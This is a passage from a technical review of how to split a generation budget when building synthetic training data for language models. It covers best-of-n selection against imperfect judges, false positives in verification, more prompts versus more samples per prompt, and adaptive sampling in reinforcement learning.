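Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation using a sample of answers that have both proxy and true reward scores. In experiments with small proxy judges, it found the peak in true reward when there was one. Some proxies disagreed with the true reward from the start, and for those the best choice was not to select among answers at all.

The true reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that it has at most one, whatever the function q. Suppose answers are good if the judge ranks them between the 85th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a good answer 10% of the time for n = 1, 40% for n = 10, 2% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 10,000. The theorem does hold if q rises and then falls at most once. Computing the whole curve from the calibration sample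 is safer than stopping at the first solution of the equation.

The safe amount of selection also depends on how much data trained the judge. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, rewards follow a bell curve and the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The achievable gain grows as

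√min(ln M, K),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further selection adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so the useful n can grow as a power of M. The upper and lower limits in their proofs correspond to growth in proportion to M and to √M.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-weight gold judge and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed √ln M closely (R² = 0.992), though ln M fitted about equally well (0.990). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only 40%, so adding labels to improve the judge also has steeply diminishing returns. The gold judge is again a model rather than people. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so the rule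 for choosing n remains a theoretical prediction.

### False positives when answers are right or wrong

A judge that only accepts or rejects can't rank answers, but it can accept wrong ones. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + 0.02(1 − p)),

where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. This is 98% for p = 0.5 but only 34% for p = 0.01. The same judge produces nearly clean data on an easy prompt and mostly wrong data on a hard one.

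The effect of n depends on which accepted answers the developer keeps. From n samples on one prompt, the judge accepts on average np correct answers and 0.02n(1 − p) wrong ones. If the developer keeps them all, n cancels out of the expected share of wrong answers among them. The same is true for a whole prompt bank if every prompt gets the same n.

That isn't true if the developer keeps one accepted answer per prompt. The table shows the result for a bank where half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01.

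| n | Easy prompts with an accepted answer | Hard prompts with an accepted answer | False share, keeping one per prompt | False share, keeping all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 3% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 11% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 26% | 15% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 33% | 5.5% |

Hard prompts rarely contribute an answer at small n, but nearly all of them do as n grows, and two-thirds of those answers are wrong. Prompts that the model can't solve at all are worse, because every accepted answer to them is wrong. The judge accepts at least one answer on 18% of these prompts after ten samples and on 87% after a hundred. Coverage measured with this judge would therefore approach 100% even on these prompts.

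Keeping all accepted answers avoids the rise in the false share, but only because correct answers to easy prompts far outnumber the rest. Two-thirds of the accepted answers to hard prompts are still wrong. A developer could drop every prompt whose acceptance rate is close to the judge's false-positive rate. In 100 samples per prompt, the judge would accept about two answers if the prompt is impossible, three if p = 0.01 and twelve if p = 0.1. A cutoff at seven accepted answers would remove nearly all the impossible prompts and keep most of those with p = 0.1. It would also remove nearly all those with p = 0.01, whose rare correct answers could teach the model the most.

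A second check on the accepted answers works much better, if its errors are independent of the first check's. The false-positive rate falls from 2% to 0.04%, and the correct share at p = 0.01 rises from 34% to 96%. No number of extra samples could achieve this. The second check adds little work, because only about 3% of the answers to such a prompt pass the first. However, a judge that reads the same answer twice may well repeat its mistake, and a faulty program test will accept the same bug every time.

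### Paying for better judging

If a sample costs g and a judge call costs j, a budget of b for one prompt pays for b/(g + vj) samples with v calls each. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) varied the number of samples and the number of calls. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, questions without answers and had the same model judge its own solutions. In one check, the model inferred the question from the solution, and the result was compared with the real question. A second check covered facts and logic, and a third covered overall correctness. The model repeated every check v times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed every time.

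Lee and Liang tried one, four and eight samples per question, with no checks or with v set to 1, 3 or 5. In mathematics, eight samples with v = 5 did best, raising accuracy from 59.3% to 69.3% on one competition benchmark and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another. With few samples, stricter checking sometimes hurt because too few solutions survived. In programming, training on unchecked solutions made the model worse, while training on checked ones improved it.

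Strict checking needs more samples because it rejects many correct solutions, as a rough calculation shows. Each round of checks takes four calls, so v = 5 means up to 20 calls per solution. If each call independently accepts a correct solution 95% of the time, only 36% of correct solutions pass all 20. For a question that the model solves half the time, the chance that at least one correct solution passes is 18% with one sample and 79% with eight.

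The best setting in mathematics was also the most expensive. Its eight solutions per question needed up to 160 judge calls, so the 53,125 math questions would have required 425,000 solutions and up to 8.5 million judge calls. If a judge call costs about as much as a solution, the same budget would pay for about 33 solutions per question with v = 1. Lee and Liang didn't test this, so their results show that sampling and checking work well together but not how to divide a fixed budget between them. In science, the largest setting wasn't always best. On one of the two benchmarks, four samples with v = 3 gave a gain of 6.2 points, while eight samples with v = 5 gave 1.5.

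The type of check may matter as well. When Lee and Liang replaced the series of checks with a single question about whether the solution was correct, again asked five times, the average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. But the series of checks used four times as many calls, so some of the difference may come from the extra computing power. Once the model has learned from the results, it benefits from the checking without having to repeat it. Applying the full procedure to each test problem took up to 168 model calls, and in five of six comparisons it was less accurate than a single answer from the trained model.

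A program can sometimes improve judging without another language model. An answer key can accept a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) used a program to look for such cases. It recalculated the arithmetic steps it could find, looked for contradictory intermediate values and rejected impossible quantities, such as negative numbers of people. Zhang drew eight samples for each GSM8K training problem from a 4-billion-weight model. Of the 59,784 solutions, 46,836 had the right answer, and 30,983 of those also passed the other checks. The program rejected about 34% of the solutions that an answer key would have kept.

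After one round of training, the stricter filter gave 84.2% accuracy on the test problems, slightly below the 84.8% from the answer key alone. After five rounds, it was ahead by 91.0% to 85.8%, which is consistent with errors accumulating when each model learns from the previous one's output. Without any filter, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 73.2%. The stricter filter also did better on MATH-500, which the model was not trained on, with 51.2% against 46.2%.

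The 34% rejection rate probably overstates the share of solutions that were faulty. The program relies on simple text matching, so it can flag a legitimate change in a quantity as a contradiction. It also misses errors, since it allows mistakes in up to a fifth of the arithmetic steps and passes the arithmetic of any solution in which it finds no steps. Brown and colleagues found far fewer faulty solutions among the correct GSM8K answers they read, though these came from another model. Zhang's result comes from one model trained on one set of problems. If it holds more widely, the checks can improve the judge while using almost no computing power themselves. Their main drawback is that they discard samples, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as many to keep the same number of solutions as with the answer key alone.

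## More prompts or more samples per prompt

Suppose a developer can draw 6,400 samples for one round of supervised training and draws the same number for every prompt. Half of the available prompts are easy, and the model solves them with probability 0.3 per sample. The other half are hard, and it solves them with probability 0.01. The judge makes no mistakes. The table gives the expected number of prompts solved at least once.

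| Split (P × n) | Easy prompts solved | Hard prompts solved | All prompts solved | Correct answers per solved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 × 1 | 960 | 32 | 992 | 1 |
| 1,600 × 4 | 608 | 31.5 | 639 | 1.6 |
| 100 × 64 | 50 | 23.7 | 74 | 13.5 |

All three splits produce 992 correct answers on average. They differ in how many prompts those answers cover, and breadth (more prompts) beats depth (more samples on each) even among the hard prompts. For prompts with success rate p, the expected number solved is

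(C/n) × (1 − (1 − p)^n),

which falls as n rises, since the returns on each prompt diminish. The fall is slow while n is far below 1/p. Four samples on each of 800 hard prompts solve almost as many as one sample on each of 3,200.

Drawing more samples per prompt raises the share of hard prompts in the training set. If the developer keeps one correct answer per solved prompt, that share is 3% at n = 1 and 32% at n = 64. This is a weak argument for more samples per prompt, because the developer could get the same mix at n = 1 by discarding most of the answers to easy prompts, and would still have more hard prompts, 32 instead of 24.

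### What could reverse the result

The simplest reason to take more samples per prompt is that the prompts have run out. A developer with only 1,600 prompts can't choose the broadest split. Once each prompt has one sample, the rest of the budget has to go on more samples from the same prompts.

New prompts may also cost money, or come without the answer key or tests that the judge needs. If obtaining a usable prompt costs as much as c samples, the budget pays for C/(n + c) prompts. With c = 10, one sample per prompt now solves only about 90 prompts, while the best choice, six samples on each of 400 prompts, solves 188. With c = 100, the best n rises to about 16, so even expensive prompts don't justify hundreds of samples each in this example.

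Learning might also require several answers to the same prompt, for instance to show the model which parts of a solution are essential. If a prompt is useful only with at least two correct answers, one sample per prompt yields no useful prompts. Four samples per prompt yield about 279, six yield the maximum of 310, and 64 yield only 57. Most of the evidence below bears on whether models learn this way.

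### Why estimating an average is a different task

Statistics offers a general argument for breadth. Suppose the developer only wants to estimate the model's average success rate. Let V_between be the variance of the success rate from prompt to prompt, and V_within the average variance among answers to the same prompt. With P prompts and n samples on each, the estimate has variance V_between/P + V_within/(Pn). Substituting P = C/n gives

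(n·V_between + V_within)/C.

For a fixed total number of samples, the between-prompt part of the variance grows with n, the number of samples per prompt, while the within-prompt part stays the same. One sample per prompt is therefore best unless all prompts have the same success rate, in which case the split doesn't matter. In the example, V_between is 0.021 and V_within is 0.110, so the standard error is 0.45 percentage points at n = 1, 0.55 at n = 4 and 1.5 at n = 64. If obtaining a prompt uses as much of the budget as drawing c samples, the best n is √(c·V_within/V_between), or about 7 for c = 10.

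The formula also applies to a single training step, because the step follows an average over examples, and one answer per prompt makes that average least noisy. But training takes many steps, often over the same examples, and its aim is a model that does well on new prompts. A model that sees only one answer to each prompt can memorise it, including its incidental details. Several answers to the same prompt make this harder, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

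A prediction task outside ordinary language-model training shows that the benefit can be real. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from a prompt how many tokens a language model's answer would contain, which helps a provider schedule its hardware. The longest answer to a prompt can be three or four times the median length, so they scored each prediction against the median length of 16 answers. With the total number of training answers fixed, they compared one answer per prompt with several answers per prompt on fewer prompts.

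The table gives the average error in tokens for two language models, with the number of answers per prompt in brackets.

| Prompts | Older predictor (1) | New predictor (1) | New predictor (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents, Qwen | 67.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 (3) |
| Long documents, Llama | 48.1 | 43.5 | 40.8 (5) |
| Chat, Qwen | 138.5 | 130.6 | 128.3 (3) |
| Chat, Llama | 102.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 (2) |

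Wang and colleagues compare the last column with the older predictor, so the difference reflects both the repeated answers and a better method. The fairer comparison is with the new predictor at one answer per prompt. By that comparison, repeated answers cut the error on long documents by 12% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, although the Qwen predictor was trained on only 1,263 prompts instead of 3,789. On chat prompts the gain was about 2%, roughly the size of the variation between training runs. On math problems, one answer per prompt was best.

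The long-document result is surprising given the formula. The network's loss was the same as if every answer had been a separate training example, so one answer per prompt should have given the least noisy steps. Memorisation may explain the result, because a network can fit one unusual length exactly but has to compromise between three different ones. It is unclear how far this applies to a model learning to write solutions, because the extra answers there are worked reasoning, not noisy measurements of one number.

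### Fixed and expanded question pools

*When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It distinguishes fixed-source synthesis, which draws more answers from the same questions and the same generating model, from source expansion, which adds new questions or a better generator. Many earlier studies increased both at once, so their results can't show which one helped.

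Their training questions came from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level exam questions, and included 1,833 in mathematics and 2,010 in physics. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, answered each question repeatedly until there were 32 correct answers to it. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-7B, on all the questions, a random half or a random quarter. Within each budget, they used more answers per question for the smaller sets to keep the total number of examples equal. In mathematics, the smallest budget was about 1,800 examples, which meant one answer to every question or four answers to each of about 460. The largest was about 14,700 examples, which meant eight answers to every question or 32 to each of the 460.

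In mathematics, the full and quarter pools of questions performed about equally at the smallest budget, and the full pool did better at large budgets. In physics, the full pool did better at every budget. The mathematics result makes sense if the first few answers to a question are nearly as informative as answers to new questions, but the thirtieth answer is less informative.

These budgets count accepted answers instead of generated samples. That normally makes a comparison hard to interpret, but it matters less here because the smaller pools are random subsets, so an accepted answer takes roughly as many samples to get in a small pool as in the full one. The design does differ from the usual practice of drawing the same number of samples for every prompt. Every question here supplied the same number of accepted answers, while under the usual practice easy questions supply most of them.

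Guo and colleagues found the same result in a larger test, which trained Qwen3-4B on questions from a mixture of science and technical subjects. At 320,000 examples, one answer to each of 320,000 questions beat two answers to each of 160,000 and four to each of 80,000. The advantage of using more questions grew with the budget. More questions still helped at this scale, where even the smallest pool was over forty times the size of the full mathematics pool.

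To explain the diminishing returns, Guo and colleagues treat training data as a source of many separate skills and apply the coverage formula to skills instead of prompts. With many rare skills, accuracy after r answers per question follows

P(r) ≈ P∞ − A·r^(−α),

where P∞ is a ceiling set by the questions and the generator, and A and α are fitted constants. More answers bring the model closer to the ceiling. New questions can raise the ceiling, because they may require skills that no answer to the old ones would use.

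The evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. When fitted to results for up to 16 answers, the formula predicted accuracy at 32 answers with an average error of 0.45 points. A straight line against the logarithm of r, which has no ceiling, did almost as well, with an average error of 0.54 points. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the generator, Qwen2-7B's mathematics accuracy was still rising, from 39.8% at 16 answers to 42.4% at 32. With a weaker generator and Llama-3.1-8B as the trained model, accuracy was flat, at 34.1% with 16 answers and 34.0% with 32.

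### A comparison where depth cost nothing

OpenThoughts, an open project that builds data sets for training reasoning models, got a different result. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested 1, 4 and 16 answers per question and did hold the total fixed, at 31,600 examples, so 16 answers per question left room for only about 1,975 questions. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and also varied how strictly they removed duplicate questions. The table gives the average score over eight benchmarks in math, programming and science after training on science questions.

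| Answers per question | Duplicates left in | Exact duplicates removed | Near-duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 4 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| 16 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.1 |

The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5, so most of these differences are within the noise. If anything, the scores favor depth. For math questions, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. Guha and colleagues still chose 16 because it let them build a much larger data set from the same questions, with 1.2 million examples in the final set. Their choice shows that depth did no visible harm at this size, but it doesn't show that 16 is the best number.

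The OpenThoughts result is hard to reconcile with the larger test by Guo and colleagues, where cutting the pool from 320,000 questions to 80,000 hurt performance. Having too few questions can't explain the drop, since OpenThoughts had far fewer. A model training on 31,600 long reasoning traces may mostly learn how to reason at length, which it could learn from almost any set of questions, whereas a larger data set may also teach it particular subject matter. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

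OpenThoughts also found that the value of new prompts depends on their source. With the total again fixed at 31,600, programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, while questions spread over 16 sources gave 36.4. The broader mix contained more kinds of question, but also worse ones. In the opening example, every new prompt was as good as the last, but a developer who has already used the best sources may gain less from the next thousand prompts than from second answers to the old ones.

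### Reading the AceReason regression

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a project at the chip company Nvidia, put numbers on both factors. They built seven training sets from answers by DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and trained a 7-billion-weight model on each. They then fitted

accuracy = a·log₂(prompts) + b·log₂(answers per prompt) + constant,

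where accuracy is the average over two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and two versions of a programming benchmark. They found a = 4.831 and b = 2.635, with an R² of 0.989, and concluded that extra prompts probably matter more.

Liu and colleagues rescaled both variables to a standard deviation of 1, so to get points gained per doubling, we have to divide each coefficient by its variable's original standard deviation, measured in doublings. Four of the sets have one answer per prompt, the largest has about 5.7, and the second largest has a little over half that. The standard deviation of log₂(answers per prompt) is therefore just under 1, whatever the remaining set contains. The number of prompts rises from about 36,000 to 383,000, or 3.4 doublings, and its standard deviation is between 1.05 and 1.7, depending on the sizes in between.

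Doubling the prompts therefore adds between 2.9 and 4.6 points, and doubling the answers per prompt adds about 2.8. The ratio of the first gain to the second is between 1.0 and 1.7, compared with 1.8 for the published coefficients. With a fixed total number of answers, doubling the prompts means halving the answers per prompt, so the net gain is between almost nothing and just under two points.

Even this range may be too narrow. The fit estimates three numbers from seven data points, and the sets with the most answers per prompt also have the most prompts, which makes it difficult to separate the two effects. A high R² doesn't help separate them, since accuracy rose along with both. The cleanest evidence on answers per prompt comes from comparing the sixth set with the seventh, which has about the same number of prompts but nearly twice as many answers for each. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose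 from 41.3% to 49.3%. The total number of examples also nearly doubled, so the comparison shows that more answers help, but not that they help more than new prompts would. Liu and colleagues recommend more answers as the practical alternative when new prompts become hard to find.

*OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to reason about images as well as text, has the same limitation. As the number of correct answers per question increased from one to two, four and eight, the average score on three visual math benchmarks rose from 50.5 to 52.7, 52.9 and 55.2. The training data grew from about 59,000 examples to 583,000. The result is useful for anyone with a fixed set of questions and budget to spare, but the paper didn't compare this approach with training on an equally large set of new questions.

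### Questions written by a model

A developer who has run out of prompts can ask a model to write more. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (2024), by the data company Scale AI, is an early study of this option. It started with 100 example questions, 1,000 example questions or a full data set in mathematics, general question answering and database queries. The researchers expanded each set to between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples by generating new answers, rephrasing the questions or writing new ones.

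*Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* reports that the best method depended on the ratio of the budget to the number of starting questions, which corresponds to C/D here, the number of samples available for each prompt in the bank. Generating new answers worked best at low ratios, and generating new questions worked best at high ones. The choice mattered much less once there was plenty of data.

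Guo and colleagues got a less favourable result for synthetic questions. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 write new exam questions based on the originals, which gave them about four times as many as they started with. With the same number of answers per question, training on the larger set gave better results, but that set also contained four times as many examples. When they matched the number of examples by giving the original questions four times as many answers, the original questions gave better results.

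The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Guo and colleagues went up to 32 accepted answers per original question, while the Scale AI design allowed ratios as high as 1,000, where further answers to the same question should add almost nothing. Both results are consistent with using real new questions first, then generating more answers to existing ones, and adding model-written questions once those answers become repetitive. The best point to start adding model-written questions probably depends on how much they differ from the originals.

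### Reusing examples instead of generating more

All of these comparisons are about which examples to generate, but a developer can also train on the same examples again. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) fixed the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied how many different examples those steps covered. The examples were long reasoning traces, each with a final answer. The table gives the average accuracy of Olmo3-7B, an open model, on two years of AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions.

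| Different examples | Passes over the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% |

The run in the bottom row used less than a hundredth as many examples as the run in the top row and scored more than twice as high. The gains stopped around the point where the model could reproduce its training data almost word for word. Too many passes can hurt. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

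Part of the difference arises because models trained for more passes finish more of their answers, and an unfinished answer generally counts as wrong. After a single pass, the models finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition teaches the model to end its reasoning. They describe it as an open question why memorising the examples helps with new problems.

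The experiment held the number of training steps constant, not the generation budget, so it doesn't show that fewer distinct examples are better. More examples could still help when the number of passes is fixed. In a separate test on math problems, after 16 passes, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% when an 8-billion-parameter model had written the solutions, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model had written them.

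The main lesson for choosing between more prompts and more samples per prompt is to train for long enough before comparing them. A single pass over a large data set may leave the model undertrained, and several answers to one prompt could then look valuable only because they repeat the same material. Guo and colleagues used eight passes in their main experiments, and Liu and colleagues trained until accuracy stopped rising, so undertraining from a single pass doesn't explain their results.

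### When wrong answers also teach

The opening example counted only solved prompts, but in several of these experiments wrong answers made equally good training data. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions with wrong final answers and, after 16 passes, got 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on the science questions. Training on correct solutions gave 37.3% and 23.4%. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made up for the errors. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of filtering answers to math questions, and none did better than discarding answers at random.

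If this held generally, using more prompts would have an even larger advantage. The 6,400 × 1 split would yield 6,400 useful examples on different prompts instead of 992, and there would be no need to sample a hard prompt repeatedly to get a correct answer. But in these experiments a separate, usually stronger model wrote the answers, and such a model's failed attempts can still contain a lot of good reasoning. When models learned from their own answers in Zhang's GSM8K experiment and Lee and Liang's programming experiment, both described earlier, training on unfiltered answers made them worse. In a self-improvement loop, a prompt without a correct answer may therefore contribute nothing.

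## Giving hard prompts more samples and using cheaper generators

Drawing the same number of samples for every prompt fills the training set with answers to easy prompts. With 16 samples per prompt, a prompt the model solves half the time yields eight correct answers on average, while one it solves 2% of the time averages about 0.3 and usually yields none. A developer can reduce this imbalance by drawing more samples for hard prompts, and can make samples cheaper by generating them with a smaller model.

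### The price of a hard answer

The table compares three rules on this pair of prompts: drawing the same number of samples for each, collecting eight correct answers for each, and stopping after the first two correct answers. The last row adds a limit of 64 samples per prompt to the third rule.

| Rule | Samples, p = 0.5 | Samples, p = 0.02 | Correct answers, p = 0.5 | Correct answers, p = 0.02 |
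|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 samples each | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 8 correct answers each | 16 | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| Stop after 2 correct | 4 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop after 2 correct or 64 samples | 4 | 55 | 2 | 1.1 |

Under every rule, a correct answer takes an average of 2 samples for the easy prompt and 50 for the hard one. The rules differ only in how many correct answers they collect for each prompt. Collecting eight per prompt takes 13 times as many samples as equal sampling, and 96% of those samples go to the hard prompt. Stopping after two correct answers per prompt takes 104 samples on average, while giving both prompts the same number of samples, enough for the hard one to average two correct answers, would take 200.

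If new prompts are plentiful, answers to hard prompts must be very valuable to justify giving those prompts more samples. In the earlier example with 6,400 samples, one sample per prompt solved 960 easy prompts and 32 hard ones. Sampling each prompt until its first success would solve about 62 of each, so the developer would give up about 900 easy prompts to solve 30 more hard ones. With a fixed prompt bank, the developer gives up much less, because further samples on the easy prompts soon add little.

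### DART-Math

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a public data set made by rejection sampling, which had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest training problems in MATH. They then had DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open math model, answer the MATH and GSM8K training problems under two other rules. Under the first, they kept sampling until every problem had 40 correct answers. Under the second, they set each problem's target in proportion to the model's failure rate on it, with 192 correct answers for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest.

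Each rule produced about 590,000 examples, and equal sampling produced a third data set of the same size. The table gives the average accuracy on six math benchmarks after training on each data set.

| Trained model | Equal samples | Equal correct answers | More correct answers for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
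| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

Most of the gain came from evening out the number of answers per problem, and favouring hard problems added little more. The two stronger models gained only about a point. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, in which case new problems would help them more than new answers.

The comparison matches the number of training examples, not the generation budget. The researchers drew about 150 million samples to keep fewer than 1.2 million, and equal sampling would have needed far fewer. Many of those samples were spent on the last few percent of problems. Reaching the target on 90% of the problems would have taken about 5 million samples with equal targets and over 15 million with targets that rise with difficulty.

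Adding one correct answer for each hard problem that equal sampling had missed did little to improve accuracy on MATH. For easy problems, a single answer each was enough to raise GSM8K accuracy by about eight points when the data set was small. So it seems reasonable to stop sampling after the first correct answer for easy prompts, but not for hard ones.

### Dividing the samples in a reinforcement-learning step

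Only mixed groups, with both right and wrong answers, provide a training signal in GRPO. The chance of one is 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n, and the expected number of samples until both kinds have appeared is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1.

If a model solves a prompt with probability p, the expected number of samples needed to get both a correct and an incorrect answer is 3 for p = 0.5 and about 50 for p = 0.02 or p = 0.98, so very easy prompts waste samples too. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 256 prompts per step and 8 samples per prompt. The share of samples in mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, stayed below 60% throughout and fell to about 20% by step 1,000.

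Their alternative treats each step as a knapsack problem, the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The value of giving a prompt n samples is the chance that they include both successes and failures, multiplied by p(1 − p)², where p is the prompt's success rate. The second factor estimates how much one update would raise that rate. It peaks at p = 1/3 and is zero for prompts the model never solves. A program then divides the 2,048 samples among the prompts to maximize total value, using success rates from the previous pass over the data. Some prompts received as many as 93 samples.

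For four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues report average gains of 1.9 to 3.8 points over equal sampling. The 2.7-point gain they report for Qwen3-4B-Instruct looks too large, because the scores on the individual benchmarks imply only about half a point. The saving in samples is clearer. With their method and 1,024 samples per step, the 7-billion-weight model scored 45.5, about the same as the 45.2 it scored with equal sampling and 2,048 samples.

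Other researchers favour hard prompts more strongly. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) gives the next sample to the prompt where it is most likely to produce a first success. Another rule aims to reduce noise. If training averages the accepted answers to each prompt, the noise in that average is proportional to 1/(np), where n is the number of samples for the prompt and p is the chance that a sample is accepted. Minimising the total noise across prompts for a fixed number of samples makes n proportional to 1/√p. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, refine this rule by also considering the size of each prompt's gradient. They report that training converged two to four times as fast as with equal sampling.

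The table shows how each rule would divide 32 samples between the two example prompts if their success rates were known.

| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples | 16 | 16 |
| Knapsack value | 9 | 23 |
| Most likely first success | 6 | 26 |
| Proportional to 1/√p | 5 | 27 |
| Proportional to 1/p | 1 | 31 |

The last rule equalises the expected number of correct answers across prompts. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reinforce-Ada* that it may give the hardest prompts too many samples. One of their methods samples in proportion to 1/√p instead and compensates by giving hard prompts more weight in the update.

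### Estimating difficulty before sampling

All but the first of these rules require the success rate, which the developer doesn't know. A small pilot run is least reliable for the prompts that matter most, since eight samples at a success rate of 0.02 contain no success 85% of the time. Xiong and colleagues point out that an estimate of zero can lead the developer to discard such a prompt. They instead combine results from earlier passes, giving recent ones more weight, and keep the estimate above zero.

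Another common approach, from a method called DAPO, is to draw full groups for more prompts than necessary and keep only the mixed groups, which can multiply the amount of generation required. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, avoid much of this waste by using past rewards to predict which prompts the model will partly solve, though no past rewards are available at the start of training.

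Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, fill that gap with a smaller model. A 3-billion-parameter model answered each of 250 math problems 16 times, and its success rates served as first guesses for those of a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers counted each guess as only four observations, so that the larger model's results could soon override it. At every step, they chose the eight prompts most likely to produce a mixed group and drew eight samples for each, so the method selects prompts but doesn't vary the number of samples per selected prompt.

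Over sixteen runs, the first guesses cut the share of useless groups in the first ten steps by 55%, compared with the same selection method without them. Final accuracy was about the same. Combined with DAPO, they reduced generation by 10.6%, from 8,256 samples to 7,381, with equal accuracy.

Those 875 saved samples must offset the compute used to generate 4,000 answers from the smaller model. If compute per token is proportional to model size and the answers are equally long, the method breaks even after about two runs on the same problems. A problem's difficulty for the smaller model also doesn't always match its difficulty for the larger one. Of the 76 problems most likely to give the larger model mixed groups, the smaller model always solved or always failed 21, which put them near the bottom of the initial ranking.

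### Prompts that never yield a correct answer

The main objection to favouring hard prompts is that some of them use up samples without yielding a correct answer. Even with the extra samples, the 7-billion-parameter model in the *Knapsack RL* experiment failed every attempt on 3,596 of 17,917 prompts at the end of training, only 197 fewer than under equal sampling. It had never answered 3,019 of those prompts correctly during training.

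Xiong and colleagues reply that many apparent failures come from drawing too few samples. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.5% of a set of training problems with one attempt per problem and 81.3% with 256. This shows that the model could solve most of the problems, but not that solving them was worth up to 256 samples each. Li and colleagues argue that dropping every unsolved prompt would remove the examples the model could learn most from. That is a good reason to retry those prompts occasionally, but not to sample them without limit.

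The more convincing reply is that a developer can limit the loss. *Knapsack RL* gives prompts with no recorded success only the samples left over after the other prompts get theirs, and more are left over as the model masters more prompts. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) stops sampling a prompt once a mix of correct and incorrect answers looks unlikely. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) caps the samples per prompt, partly to avoid overfitting. A cap matters even more if the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers.

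### Giving more new tasks to weak skills

A developer can also measure difficulty for kinds of task instead of single prompts. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorPilot*, did this for an 8-billion-weight model that uses software tools. They defined 100 behaviours, such as recovering from an error or passing a result from one tool to the next, and tested the model on 50 tasks for each. They then divided the next round's new tasks among the behaviours in proportion to failure rates. A behaviour the model failed 80% of the time got four times as many new tasks as one it failed 20% of the time.

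Starting from 4,000 tasks, they added about 2,000 in each of three rounds. The average score on two benchmarks rose from 46.7 to 51.5, compared with 48.2 when every behaviour got the same number of new tasks and 47.4 when the numbers were random. The results are noisy. With equal numbers, the score fell to 44.5 after the first round before recovering, so the 3.3-point lead over that method is only moderate evidence of an advantage. Each round also used 5,000 test tasks, more than the 2,000 or so added for training, and comparing the methods at equal training-task counts ignores these test tasks.

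Behaviours that the smaller model always fails are less of a problem here because a stronger model, with 27 billion parameters, wrote the training answers and can still produce correct examples. If the smaller model had to learn from its own answers, allocating tasks by failure rate would give the most tasks to the behaviours least likely to yield correct examples.

### Three samples for the price of one

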